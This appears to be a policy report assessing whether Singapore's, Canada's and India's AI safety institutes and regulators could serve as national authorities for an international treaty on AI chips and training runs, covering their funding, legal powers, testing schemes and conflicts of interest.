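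| Work on AI | Policy, guidelines and foreign partnerships | Testing tools and accreditation of testing firms | Research and tests of AI models |
| Published funding for AI safety | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Part of a S$50 million grant |
| AI safety staff | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Power to compel companies | Telecoms, media and data protection now, large data centres later | None | None |

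### How the three bodies fit together

IMDA is a statutory board, a public body that an act of parliament creates to do a particular job. It regulates telecoms and media and oversees data protection (IMDA, *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*, 2022). Its work on AI has mostly been voluntary guidance, including a framework for AI agents in January 2026.

IMDA is also the government agency responsible for Singapore AISI. According to the institute's *About Us* page, IMDA develops policy and deals with foreign governments and institutes, while the Digital Trust Centre does the technical work. This division resembles the one between a national authority and its technical agent, although no law sets it out.

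IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government funding body, gave the Digital Trust Centre S$50 million, starting in October 2022, to study technologies that help people trust digital services. The government designated the centre as Singapore's AI safety institute in 2024, according to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*.

The grant therefore wasn't sized for an AI safety institute, let alone a treaty authority. It also pays for research on data privacy, a place for businesses to try new privacy tools, and the training of 100 researchers. How much goes to AI safety is unconfirmed, as is any later funding. Even the full S$50 million (a little under US$40 million) is less than the roughly US$55 million J-AISI received in one supplementary budget.

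Singapore AISI's researchers test how AI models behave in different languages and whether AI agents leak data, often with other institutes. They also study effects on people, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. This work could help if a treaty required model tests, but none of the institute's listed projects covers counting chips or checking a data centre's power use. Its staff also have no right to enter a company's premises.

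IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 to develop testing tools with companies and outside programmers. The foundation's *About the Foundation* page describes it as a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA. It is a company limited by guarantee, which means its members promise to cover a set amount of its debt instead of buying shares. Scam.SG's *AI Verify Foundation Ltd*, a profile based on the company register, lists eight officers, but these are normally directors and company secretaries, so the figure doesn't show how many staff the foundation has.

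### What an AI Verify report contains

The foundation is named after AI Verify, a toolkit that combines software tests with a checklist. IMDA released the toolkit for an international pilot in May 2022 and made it open source a year later. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, which reproduces IMDA's announcement, explains how the toolkit works.

A company runs the toolkit on its own systems. The software carries out technical tests on three principles:

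- fairness, for example whether a bank's model rejects more loan applicants from one group than another
- explainability, for example which facts about an applicant affected the decision most
- robustness, for example whether a slightly blurred photograph changes the model's answer.

The company also completes process checks, which record how it manages the AI system. These cover the same three principles and eight others: transparency, repeatability, safety, security, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and wider social and environmental benefit. The toolkit combines the test results and process checks in a report that the company can share with shareholders or customers.

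When IMDA made the toolkit open source, its technical tests worked on models that classify or predict from tables and images. Large language models, the type behind chatbots, needed other methods. Singapore AISI now tests them with Moonshot, a separate open-source tool, and in January 2026 IMDA published a guide to testing applications built on them.

An AI Verify report can help a careful company find faults, but the company chooses the model, supplies the test data, answers the checklist and decides who sees the result. It could test several versions of a model and publish only the best report, or test one version and sell another. Because the code is open source, a dishonest company could also alter its own copy of the tests.

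An outsider can verify a company's claim only by controlling part of the evidence. An inspector might choose the test data on the day of the test and check that the tested model is the one customers use. AI Verify does not provide for this, and IMDA does not claim that the toolkit guarantees a system is safe.

The reports would also leave out most of what a treaty would regulate. A developer could pass all three technical tests with a model whose training exceeded a compute limit, because the tests do not measure how many operations the training used or identify where the chips were.

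### Accredited testing firms

Singapore has since begun to accredit outside testers. Its minister for digital development and information, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the AI Verify Foundation runs, on 18 May 2026. According to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the foundation wanted to help businesses find competent testers, because there were few of them and no clear definition of a qualified tester.

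The programme has launched, and on 14 October 2026 IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Nurdianah Md Nur's *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* had listed seven firms that showed early interest: these five, Advai and Ernst & Young.

To accredit a firm under its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, AI Verify Foundation checks the firm's testing services against guidelines such as IMDA's guide for applications built on language models. It also looks at the firm's track record, commitment to doing business in Singapore, finances and capacity to take on work, and checks that the firm can do what it advertises.

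Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers only specified kinds of testing, a limit Ng stressed at the launch, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). A firm accredited to test whether a chatbot gives harmful answers would not automatically be accredited to test an agent that makes payments.

If a treaty required tests of 20 models in the same month, IMDA could hire several of these firms at once and have Singapore AISI check their work. South Korea's institute director hopes to hand some evaluations to specialist companies like these, and Singapore now has a list of them.

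They would make poor technical agents for the rest of the job, mainly because they have the wrong skills. The programme is for firms that test applications of generative AI. Such a firm might be good at getting a hospital's chatbot to reveal patient records but have nobody who can read a data centre's power logs or reconstruct a training run. Practical experience is limited too. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reports that the foundation's earlier testing scheme covered 30 applications between February 2025 and May 2026, or about two a month.

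The programme also creates a conflict of interest. It is meant to help businesses that want their own AI systems tested, and the foundation introduces accredited firms to potential customers. A tester that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Accounting firms face the same pressure when they audit companies that pay them, and PwC also sells audit and consulting services to many kinds of business. Under a treaty, the authority would have to choose and pay the tester itself, and bar it from working for the inspected company for some years before and after the inspection.

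Accreditation also covers the tester, not the systems it tests. An assessment describes a system only at the time of the test, and the foundation warns that it does not cover later changes. A treaty authority would need to know whether a developer had continued training the model after the test.

A law could solve some of these problems by letting IMDA appoint accredited testers for a particular inspection, giving them the same duty of secrecy as officials and punishing them for leaks or false findings. IMDA would also need a new category of accreditation for checking chips and training records. Until then, the firms are better suited to testing models under IMDA's direction than to checking declarations.

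### Google, Microsoft and IBM on the committee

The AI Verify Foundation has a more obvious conflict of interest than its testers do. Its seven premier members at its launch in June 2023 were IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek. A treaty could cover Google and Microsoft both as AI model developers and as data centre operators. The two companies also run cloud services large enough to need one of the new licences, according to Lee (2026), *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*.

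A defender of the arrangement could reply that the companies bring expertise the government lacks and that membership gives them no control. The AI Verify Foundation's membership charter partly supports this. Each premier member appoints one representative to a governing committee, which mainly gives "guidance" on strategy, tool development and membership. According to a footnote, premier members are not members of the company under its constitution and have no members' rights under Singapore's Companies Act. IMDA, as the owner, should therefore be able to overrule the committee.

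The voting rules give the companies more influence than that footnote suggests. The committee gives guidance, but it also sets the direction of the foundation's plan for new products. Each premier member has one vote, and IMDA has no veto under the charter. The committee decides by majority vote, and two-thirds of the representatives must attend.

With the original seven members, five representatives would be a quorum, so the five American companies could have met and won a vote without IMDA. They could also have amended the charter, which takes two-thirds of all the premier members' representatives. IBM owns Red Hat, so two of the five votes belonged to one corporate group. The premier membership may have changed since 2023, which would change these vote counts.

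If someone proposed that the foundation build a tool to check how much computing a cloud customer uses, companies that sell cloud services could vote to rank it last. Outsiders would probably never find out, because committee meetings are confidential unless the committee decides otherwise. The charter does not require members to abstain when a decision affects their own business. No evidence has emerged that members have used their votes this way.

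The reply is therefore right about legal control of the company but less convincing about control of the company's work. An organisation that makes free testing tools can reasonably give industry votes in return for its help. Such votes would be unacceptable in a national authority, even if IMDA could overrule them, because other states could not see whether IMDA had needed to do so.

The charter neither gives the committee a role in deciding which testers to accredit nor rules one out. The companies can also influence the standards in other ways. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among more than 20 organisations that advised on IMDA's new kit for testing AI agents (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Such consultation is normal, and the kit would probably be worse without it. But if the kit became a treaty standard, someone without a commercial interest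 would have to approve it.

IMDA is less exposed to companies than the foundation is, but it has the same double role as the ministries in Japan and South Korea. It is supposed to develop the digital economy and maintain a pro-business environment while regulating parts of that economy. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reports that IMDA also announced a partnership with Microsoft on AI safety in June 2026. IMDA would therefore be investigating its own partner if Microsoft filed a doubtful declaration.

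### Powers over data centres and chip traders

Singapore's existing laws give officials little power to ask data centres what their chips are doing. Senior minister of state Tan Kiat How told parliament that earlier standards on resilience and energy use were voluntary, according to AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026). The amended Cybersecurity Act requires major data centres to report, but only on cyber incidents. The new bill will add much broader powers once it takes effect. The most promising law for overseeing chip traders is the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, under which Singapore Customs controls exports of listed goods. It is unconfirmed whether officials could use it to demand records of every AI chip sale, including sales within Singapore. The United States began requiring its own licences for sales of advanced chips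 to Singapore in November 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026), but companies apply for those licences in Washington.

The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) creates two licences, and a large data centre may need both.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational digital infrastructure | Shared and cloud data centres with at least 10 megawatts of computing equipment, and cloud companies with average yearly revenue of at least S$100 million from users in Singapore | Security measures, recovery plans and incident reports |
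| Data centre | Data centres with at least 3 megawatts of computing equipment | Energy efficiency |

Singapore has about 70 data centres, and Lee reports that about two-thirds of them will need the first licence. IMDA could keep a register of that size with a small team. Under the chemical weapons treaty's formula for Schedule 3 sites and other organic chemical plants, 70 declared sites would receive at most six or seven routine inspections a year in total.

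The bill's enforcement clauses address several of the tests for a national authority. Licensed data centres must submit regular reports, which could become treaty declarations. Another clause lets IMDA obtain information to determine whether a building is a data centre, which would help it look for undeclared sites. The bill also separates officers' ordinary powers of entry from entry under a warrant during an investigation, as a law implementing a treaty should.

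The energy rules might be even more useful. Operators work out a data centre's efficiency by comparing the energy the whole site uses with the energy that reaches the computers. IMDA could check the computers' energy use against what an operator declares about its chips. If an operator declared that its chips had been idle throughout June but the computers had used almost their full power supply, officials could ask the operator to explain the discrepancy.

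Penalties are higher than under Japan's or South Korea's AI rules. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MDDI and IMDA consult on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) describes a draft with a maximum fine of S$1 million or a share of turnover, whichever is higher. Lee gives that share as 10 per cent of turnover in Singapore in the version that passed. An operator with S$200 million in turnover there could be fined up to S$20 million. One that earned nearly all its money abroad would face at most S$1 million (a little under $800,000).

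### The law IMDA would need

IMDA is the only one of the three Singapore could sensibly name as its national authority. It is a public body with its own legal basis, it already handles foreign partnerships on AI safety, and it will soon know the country's large data centres. Singapore AISI could be its technical agent, with accredited firms helping to test models. The foundation should not take part in inspections, although its tools might be useful.

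Singapore Customs, the national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, is the main alternative, but it would have to rely on IMDA for nearly everything that happened to chips after import. The two could share the work, with Customs required to pass import records to IMDA.

IMDA could not start treaty work under the new bill alone. The bill concerns security, reliability and energy use, and its powers to demand information are for checking those things. If IMDA asked a cloud company which model it had trained in March, the company could object that the question had nothing to do with its licence. IMDA will be able to set licence conditions, but a court might reject one that served an unrelated purpose.

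The size thresholds would also be too high for a strict treaty. At about 1,000 H100 chips per megawatt, a site just below the 3-megawatt threshold could hold nearly 3,000 chips, well over 100 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Those chips could reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about eight days. The existing thresholds would be much better suited to a treaty aimed only at the largest data centres.

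Another gap is that the S$100 million revenue test for cloud companies counts only sales to users in Singapore, so a company that rented Singaporean chips to developers abroad could stay below the threshold however much computing it sold. The owner of the building housing the chips would need a licence only if the site was large enough. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Public consultation on Digital Infrastructure Bill*, the July draft did not explain how to decide who counts as a user in Singapore.

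A treaty law would therefore have to add:

- a duty on owners, cloud companies and developers to declare AI chips and large training runs, regardless of where their customers are
- a right for international inspectors to enter with IMDA's officers, without any suspicion of a breach
- offences for false declarations and refusals, with fines based on worldwide turnover
- secrecy rules that cover IMDA, Singapore AISI and any private testers
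- a separate unit inside IMDA for treaty work, whose findings the promotional side cannot change.

The last item would also have to cover appeals. Under the bill, companies can appeal some of IMDA's decisions to the minister, who has an advisory panel to help. That is workable for a dispute about cooling equipment, but under a treaty it would let the minister who promotes Singapore's AI industry overturn a finding against one of its largest investors. It would be safer to send those appeals to a court or an independent tribunal.

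The government seems more open to such a law than it was in 2023, when IMDA announced the foundation and ruled out general AI regulation for the time being. In September 2026 Teo said that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026). Later that month the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules and perhaps a new international institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). In October the government was considering stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). None of these statements commits Singapore to admitting inspectors.

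Singapore can legislate quickly. It consulted on the draft data-centre bill in July 2026 and passed it in October with support from every member of parliament. But the law's start date is unconfirmed and officials are still working out the detailed rules, so Singapore could face a delay like the one Canada had with its chemical weapons law.

Because the rules are unfinished, IMDA can also use them to prepare for a treaty. According to Baker McKenzie, the draft let IMDA set efficiency requirements for computing equipment in future, which it could hardly do without knowing what equipment each site has. IMDA could therefore ask operators, on energy grounds alone, to include the number and type of their AI chips in their regular reports. It would then have much of a first declaration ready before any treaty existed.

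## Canada: a research institute without a statute

Canada, like Singapore, has no general AI law, and its AI institute cannot compel a company to do anything. A bill that would have let a minister order audits of AI companies died in January 2025. Another bill, which reached a parliamentary committee in autumn 2026, would create a commission that could demand documents, enter premises and fine the largest companies hundreds of millions of dollars. But that bill covers social media and chatbots, so parliament would have to pass another law before the commission could routinely ask about chips or training runs.

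### How the institute works

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is an office in the federal innovation department and has no statute or legal existence of its own. It began in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), the office coordinates policy and deals with foreign institutes, while two partners manage the research.

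One partner is the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that funds projects proposed by researchers. In 2025 it announced ten small, speculative projects and two longer ones, on AI-generated material in the courts and on AI models' bias against dialects. The other partner, the National Research Council, is a federal agency that works on projects the government chooses. The department counts 13 such projects, on subjects such as deepfakes, robots and AI agents. None of the subjects it lists involves counting chips, measuring a data centre's power use or reconstructing a training run.

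CIFAR's share of the budget is C$27 million, according to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024). That leaves about C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year, for the office and the government's projects.

Published spending is well below those amounts. CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, less than a tenth of its share (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Another C$1 million went to four projects in a British-led programme on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The institute's total spending to date, staff size and current head are unconfirmed.

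In its June 2026 AI strategy, AI for All, the government promised the institute a further C$50 million. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) lists three uses for the money: tracking new risks, technical research and "transparency evaluations" of AI models. The note does not mention new powers.

Canada's AI safety institute can ask a company for anything, but the company faces no penalty for refusing. The institute has a cooperation agreement with the Canadian developer Cohere, and 46 organisations have signed the government's voluntary code for generative AI. When the institute opened, officials had not decided whether it would try to test models before their release, according to *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024).

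Melika Carroll, Cohere's head of government affairs, told Hemmadi that start-ups were more likely to take part in tests of things their customers care about, such as privacy and security. Customer demand is a sensible basis for voluntary testing but a poor one for a treaty, because few customers will choose a chatbot based on whether its developer reports its compute accurately.

The institute has useful connections. The National Research Council is helping to lead a C$95 million project for a secure computing facility, where treaty staff could examine companies' records. In October 2026, Canada and Britain agreed to share more information on frontier AI and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

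Some of that information will pass through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Canada, Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Handling it would help Canadian staff learn to protect secrets. They would still need separate rules for a treaty inspectorate, which would employ people from countries outside the partnership.

### The powers Canada nearly had

The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also proposed a reform of privacy law. The Act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce risks, keep records, and tell the minister if a system caused or was likely to cause material harm. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations.

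As introduced, the bill would have let the innovation minister order a company to hand over those records. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules, the minister could order it to conduct an audit or hire an independent auditor, at its own expense. The minister could then order the company to fix any problems the audit found. The minister could also order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines for breaking the main duties could reach C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

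The bill also provided for an AI and Data Commissioner to help the minister enforce these rules. The commissioner would have been a senior official in the minister's department, chosen by the minister and using powers that the minister delegated. Critics thought this put the regulator too close to the minister, especially as the same department also promoted the AI industry. The commissioner would have relied on those delegated powers even when investigating a company that the minister favoured.

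The Act would have met only part of a treaty's needs. It allowed audits only when a violation was suspected, gave officials no right to enter premises, and did not require anyone to declare chips. An auditor hired by the inspected company would have had the same conflict of interest as Singapore's private testers. But the Act would have given the department practice it still lacks in demanding records from AI companies.

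Bill C-27 was stuck in committee when the institute opened. It died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, because formally ending a session kills unfinished bills (AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36*). The next government brought back its privacy reform but not its AI law. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* explains that the government's strategy called for laws on particular AI risks instead of a general one.

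### The two bills of 2026

The government introduced two of these targeted bills within a week of each other. The Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media, chatbots and some other online services. Bill C-36, the privacy bill, would rename the commission and expand its work to data protection.

| | Bill C-34 | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Online safety, including chatbots | Companies' use of personal data, including automated decisions |
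| Introduced | 10 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| Position in December 2026 | In a House of Commons committee | Unconfirmed |
| Regulator | Digital Safety Commission | Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission |
| Duty to declare AI chips or training runs | None | Unconfirmed |

The heritage committee studying C-34 had one day of public testimony left as of 5 December and will consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so the bill will probably pass the Commons, but it must also pass the Senate. Most of the debate has been about banning children under 16 from social media. On 1 December, the minister raised another possible change, adding video game platforms to the bill (Collins, *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms*, 2026).

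The commission would need time after the bill passed before it could start work. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that the Conservative MP Jacob Mantle cited a government estimate in the Commons that the regulator would probably need 12 to 18 months, or more, for appointments and first regulations. In June, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote that the new regime was probably several years away, because the bill leaves most details to regulations. The bill also leaves its starting date to a cabinet order, as Canada's chemical weapons law did.

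### What the commission could demand

*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), as introduced in June, would give the commission much stronger powers than the failed AI law would have given the minister. The commission could summon witnesses and make them produce documents, as a superior court can. Its inspectors could require anyone holding a relevant document to provide it by a set date. They could enter any place with the occupant's consent or a warrant from a justice of the peace, a junior judicial officer.

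To get a warrant, inspectors would have to show reasonable grounds to believe that the place contains relevant information and that they need to enter it. Unlike officials under South Korea's AI law, they would not need a suspected breach or a complaint. They could apply remotely, and the justice could decide without hearing the company, so they might well get a warrant within a treaty's 48-hour notice period.

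The bill also counts remote access to a computer system as entry, so an inspector in Ottawa with a warrant could examine files on a server in Alberta.

All these powers serve only to check or secure compliance with the bill's own duties. For chatbots, those duties include reducing the risk that the service encourages self-harm, incites violence or poses as a doctor. These duties apply only to publicly accessible chatbots that can imitate a lasting human relationship. The chatbot must also have more users than a threshold the government has yet to set, unless the cabinet designates it as a significant risk.

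An inspector could therefore ask how a developer trained its chatbot to respond to a suicidal user. The inspector would find it much harder to justify asking how many operations the training took or which building it took place in. The inspector could argue that a model's size affects its risks, but the developer could reply that those answers would not help show whether its safeguards work.

The same limit applies to data centres. A justice might let inspectors enter one to copy a chatbot company's safety records, but not to count the chips there. If a developer trained a model in Canada and used it only internally or sold it only abroad, the commission would have no chatbot to regulate. It also could not regulate the landlord that rented data-centre space to the developer, a gap shared by Japan's planned law.

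The commission might get closer to a declaration through the digital safety plans that chatbot companies would have to file, because one clause would let it add "any other information" to the required contents by regulation. It could try to add the training compute of the model behind each chatbot and the location of the chips. A company could fairly argue that this had too little to do with online safety, and the rule would still not cover landlords, cloud companies or unreleased models. But making the rule would be quicker than passing a new act.

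The safety plans could help with model tests even without such a rule. Companies would have to summarise their own research on chatbot behaviour that poses a risk of significant physical harm. The summaries might include research on whether a model helps people make weapons, depending on how the government defines such harm.

### Fines and secrets

The proposed fines are large enough to matter to a frontier developer. For each violation, the commission could impose a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with revenue of C$20 billion could therefore face a C$600 million penalty, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. False statements and obstruction are separate violations, which avoids the gap that South Korea's law leaves for refusals. A court could fine a regulated company up to 5 per cent of its revenue for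 false statements, obstruction or disobeying an order.

Penalties are lower for companies that do not run a regulated service. If a data-centre owner ignored an inspector's demand for documents, the government would have to prosecute it, and the maximum fine would be C$5 million or 1.5 per cent of revenue, whichever is greater. A treaty law should remove that difference, since the data-centre owner may be the only company in Canada with the records.

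The bill protects secrets less well. It forbids the commission's staff to disclose information that a company has designated as confidential if doing so could help a competitor. But the maximum fine for an individual is C$5,000 for a first offence and C$10,000 after that, while a model's weights could be worth billions. The bill also brings the commission under the Access to Information Act, so a treaty law would need a clear exemption for companies' declarations.

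Under the bill, a Canadian inspector could bring anyone "necessary to help them", such as an engineer from the Canadian AI Safety Institute. An international inspector would be there to check Canada's work, so a company's lawyer could argue that the provision does not cover them. The bill also has no clear route for passing confidential records to a treaty organisation, as its clause on cooperation agreements covers only federal departments and agencies.

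### The commission or the institute

Parliament could give the commission treaty duties without creating another body, because C-34 allows other acts to give it further powers. Parliament could instead give the Canadian AI Safety Institute its own statute and make it a regulator.

| | The commission as national authority | The institute with its own statute |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Depends on C-34 | Already an office in a department |
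| Powers | Could be extended from online safety | Parliament would have to write all of them |
| Knowledge of AI | None yet | Research and model testing |
| Knowledge of data centres | None yet | Little sign of any |
| Relations with companies | Regulator from the start | Research partner |
| Main danger | Treaty work comes last | Loses companies' and researchers' cooperation |

The institute already has experts and foreign partners, which would help it serve as a national authority. But much of that expertise belongs to universities and to CIFAR, and a statute would not turn grant holders into inspectors. The institute would also have to change how it deals with companies. Cohere, for example, might share less in a joint research project if the institute could use the results to fine the company. In its controls on chemical weapons, Japan avoided this problem by leaving the decisions to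 a minister and giving NITE only technical work.

The strongest objection to the commission is its workload. *Canada's Digital Super Regulator* (Geist 2026) criticises the plan to give one body both online safety and private-sector privacy, which Britain and Australia divide between two regulators. An AI treaty would add a third large job. The commission will already have to review safety plans from the biggest social media companies and handle complaints about intimate images, so it could easily take months to look into a puzzling electricity bill from a data centre.

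The commission would still be the better choice, provided the treaty act created a separate division with its own budget. Its inspectors would already know how to obtain a warrant and defend a penalty. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the National Research Council could serve as technical agents. Under C-34, the commission needs its minister's approval for agreements with other federal bodies, so the treaty act itself should set out their role. The foreign ministry, which already hosts the chemical weapons authority, could handle the diplomacy.

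If C-34 failed or the commission fell years behind schedule, creating a new authority would be safer than expanding the institute. The new authority would take longer to set up, but the institute could keep its research relationships.

### Distance from the department that promotes AI

The innovation department has the same conflict of interest as its counterparts in Japan and South Korea. The 2024 budget gave the institute C$50 million and provided 40 times as much, C$2 billion, for AI computing power. AI for All includes a plan to help Canadian AI companies grow into "champions". The institute has a research agreement with Cohere, and the government has a separate agreement to explore using the company's tools in public services.

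The department is also choosing which large data centres to support. It called for proposals for sites of over 100 megawatts and received more than 160. A site of that size could hold about 100,000 H100 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^24 operations in under six hours. The department scores the proposals on seven criteria, including economic benefits, energy and readiness, but none of the seven concerns inspection.

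The department could also use this role to make its support conditional on operators reporting their chips and power use and admitting inspectors. It could set these conditions by contract, without waiting for a treaty or a new law, but they would bind only operators that wanted the support.

The commission would be further from these interests. Under C-34, it would have three to five full-time members serving terms of up to five years, and the cabinet could remove them only for cause. By default it would report through the heritage minister, who does not run the AI industry programmes. But the cabinet could choose a different minister, and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, introduced the privacy bill that would widen the commission's work. A treaty act should prevent the commission from reporting through any minister responsible for promoting AI.

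Critics say the commission would still be too close to the government. At the committee on 17 November, the campaign group OpenMedia argued that the commission would have less structural independence than the Privacy Commissioner and less financial independence than the broadcasting regulator. The group wants MPs from all parties to vet nominees, and it wants the commission to have a full quorum of members before it can act (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). The cabinet alone appoints the members, whereas both chambers of parliament must approve a Privacy Commissioner (JURIST, *Canada bill would shift private-sector privacy enforcement to new data regulator*, 2026).

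For a treaty, the quorum matters most. Under C-34, the chairperson could exercise all the commission's powers alone until at least two other members took office. That would help the commission start quickly, but it would leave one recent cabinet appointee to decide whether a politically important data centre had broken the rules. The treaty act could require at least three members for findings about declarations while letting the chairperson order inspections alone.

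### The minimum legal changes

Assuming that C-34 passes roughly as introduced, a treaty act would need to do at least six things:

- require data-centre owners, cloud companies and developers to declare AI chips and large training runs, whether or not they serve Canadian users
- let the commission use its powers to check those declarations, with the same revenue-based fines for everyone who must file one
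- give international inspectors their own right to enter with Canadian escorts, and to leave monitoring equipment in place if the treaty requires it
- allow confidential records to go to the treaty organisation, exempt them from access requests and punish leaks severely
- give the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the National Research Council defined technical duties, with permanent staff to carry them out
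- protect the commission's treaty division from ministers who promote AI.

Drafters would also have to consider the provinces, because signing a treaty does not give Canada's federal parliament power over provincial matters, which include property and most local business. A federal law on data centres would therefore need its own constitutional basis, such as parliament's power over criminal law. A ban on dangerous training runs, backed by inspections and criminal penalties, would probably be easier to defend than a general licensing scheme for computing.

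The government has shown some interest in international rules, but the declarations it has signed do not give officials the right to enter a data centre. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations in September 2026, and Solomon has discussed an international AI safety organisation with other governments (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). In November, Canada joined other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

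## India: a network of research partners under voluntary guidelines

India's institute is the least developed of the five. It has a mandate and a list of research projects, but it is not a separate legal entity, and in May 2026 it was still advertising for a director. India also has no AI law. Its IT minister said in October 2026 that AI's risks now justified one, but the ministry has not yet published its consultation paper. CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, has the closest thing to a compulsory power over AI data centres, because it can demand information from them for cyber security purposes.

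### The hub and its cells

The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme that mainly pays for computing power, AI models and start-ups. The Mission is not a legal body either. It is run by a division of Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), according to MeitY's answer to a parliamentary question, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), and a job advert from Digital India Corporation (2026).

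None of the official descriptions presents the institute as a legal entity separate from the Mission. The corporation would therefore have to sign the institute's contracts and employ its staff. A law implementing a treaty could not simply place duties on the institute, because a court would have no legal entity to enforce them against. Parliament would have to assign these duties to the corporation or create a new body.

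The government announced the institute in January 2025. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes it as a hub with research partners as spokes. IndiaAI, the division that runs the Mission, invited partners to apply in May 2025 and closed applications on 9 July. Universities, research bodies, government agencies, start-ups and other companies could apply. Each partner sets up a "cell" to do the work the institute assigns it.

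This network is a cheap way to reach specialists across a large country, but it is poorly suited to a treaty. People in a cell work for the partner that hosts it, so the institute could not easily send them to a data centre at 48 hours' notice. A company that trains models could also host a cell, and might then see its rivals' declarations. The institute's choice of partners is unconfirmed.

The projects the Mission has funded are better documented. The Mission sets themes, asks for proposals and chooses which ones to fund. MeitY listed the first eight projects in December 2024.

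| Subject | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Making a trained model forget data | IIT Jodhpur |
| Artificial data to reduce bias | IIT Roorkee |
| Bias in health care systems | National Institute of Technology Raipur |
| Explainable AI for security | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology |
| Privacy in machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Center |
| Fairness of AI models | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Center |
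| Auditing of algorithms with public participation | Civic Data Labs |
| Transparency and risks of language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Center |

(IITs and IIITs are two families of Indian technology institutes.)

The Mission chose five of the more than 400 proposals submitted to its second call, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). One, by Digital Futures Lab and Karya, addresses gender bias in agricultural AI, and another, by Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad, develops security tools for generative AI. The Mission took ten months from opening the call to announcing the winners, which is acceptable for research grants but too slow for a treaty with a 30-day deadline.

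Working on the subjects in the table would not prepare anyone to check a data centre. The Telecommunication Engineering Center, a government standards body that took part in three of the eight projects, may be the most useful partner for a treaty. Its engineers already work with network equipment and would probably learn to check a data centre's connections faster than a university group that studies bias.

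### Money and staff

The Mission's original budget gave very little to safety. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, a March 2026 report by parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, reproduces the ministry's five-year figures. One crore is 10 million rupees.

| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Five-year budget | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
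| Computing capacity | ₹4,563.36 crore | 44% |
| Overheads and contingency | ₹102.69 crore | 1% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | ₹20.46 crore | 0.2% |
| Whole Mission | ₹10,371.92 crore | 100% |

The institute belongs to the Safe and Trusted AI programme, which has a budget of ₹20.46 crore (a little over US$2 million). This is about a fifth of what the Mission set aside for overheads, and roughly 4 per cent of what J-AISI received in one supplementary budget. Spread over five years, it would hardly pay for a small team of engineers, even if none of it went to research projects. It is unconfirmed whether the budget has since increased, or how many permanent staff the institute has.

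IndiaAI's recruitment notice, *Director* (2026), offers a contract post in New Delhi. The director's duties include settling the institute's scope of work, getting the hub-and-spoke model running and recruiting a team. These are a founder's tasks, yet the notice appeared some 16 months after the launch. Applications closed on 2 June, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone has taken the job.

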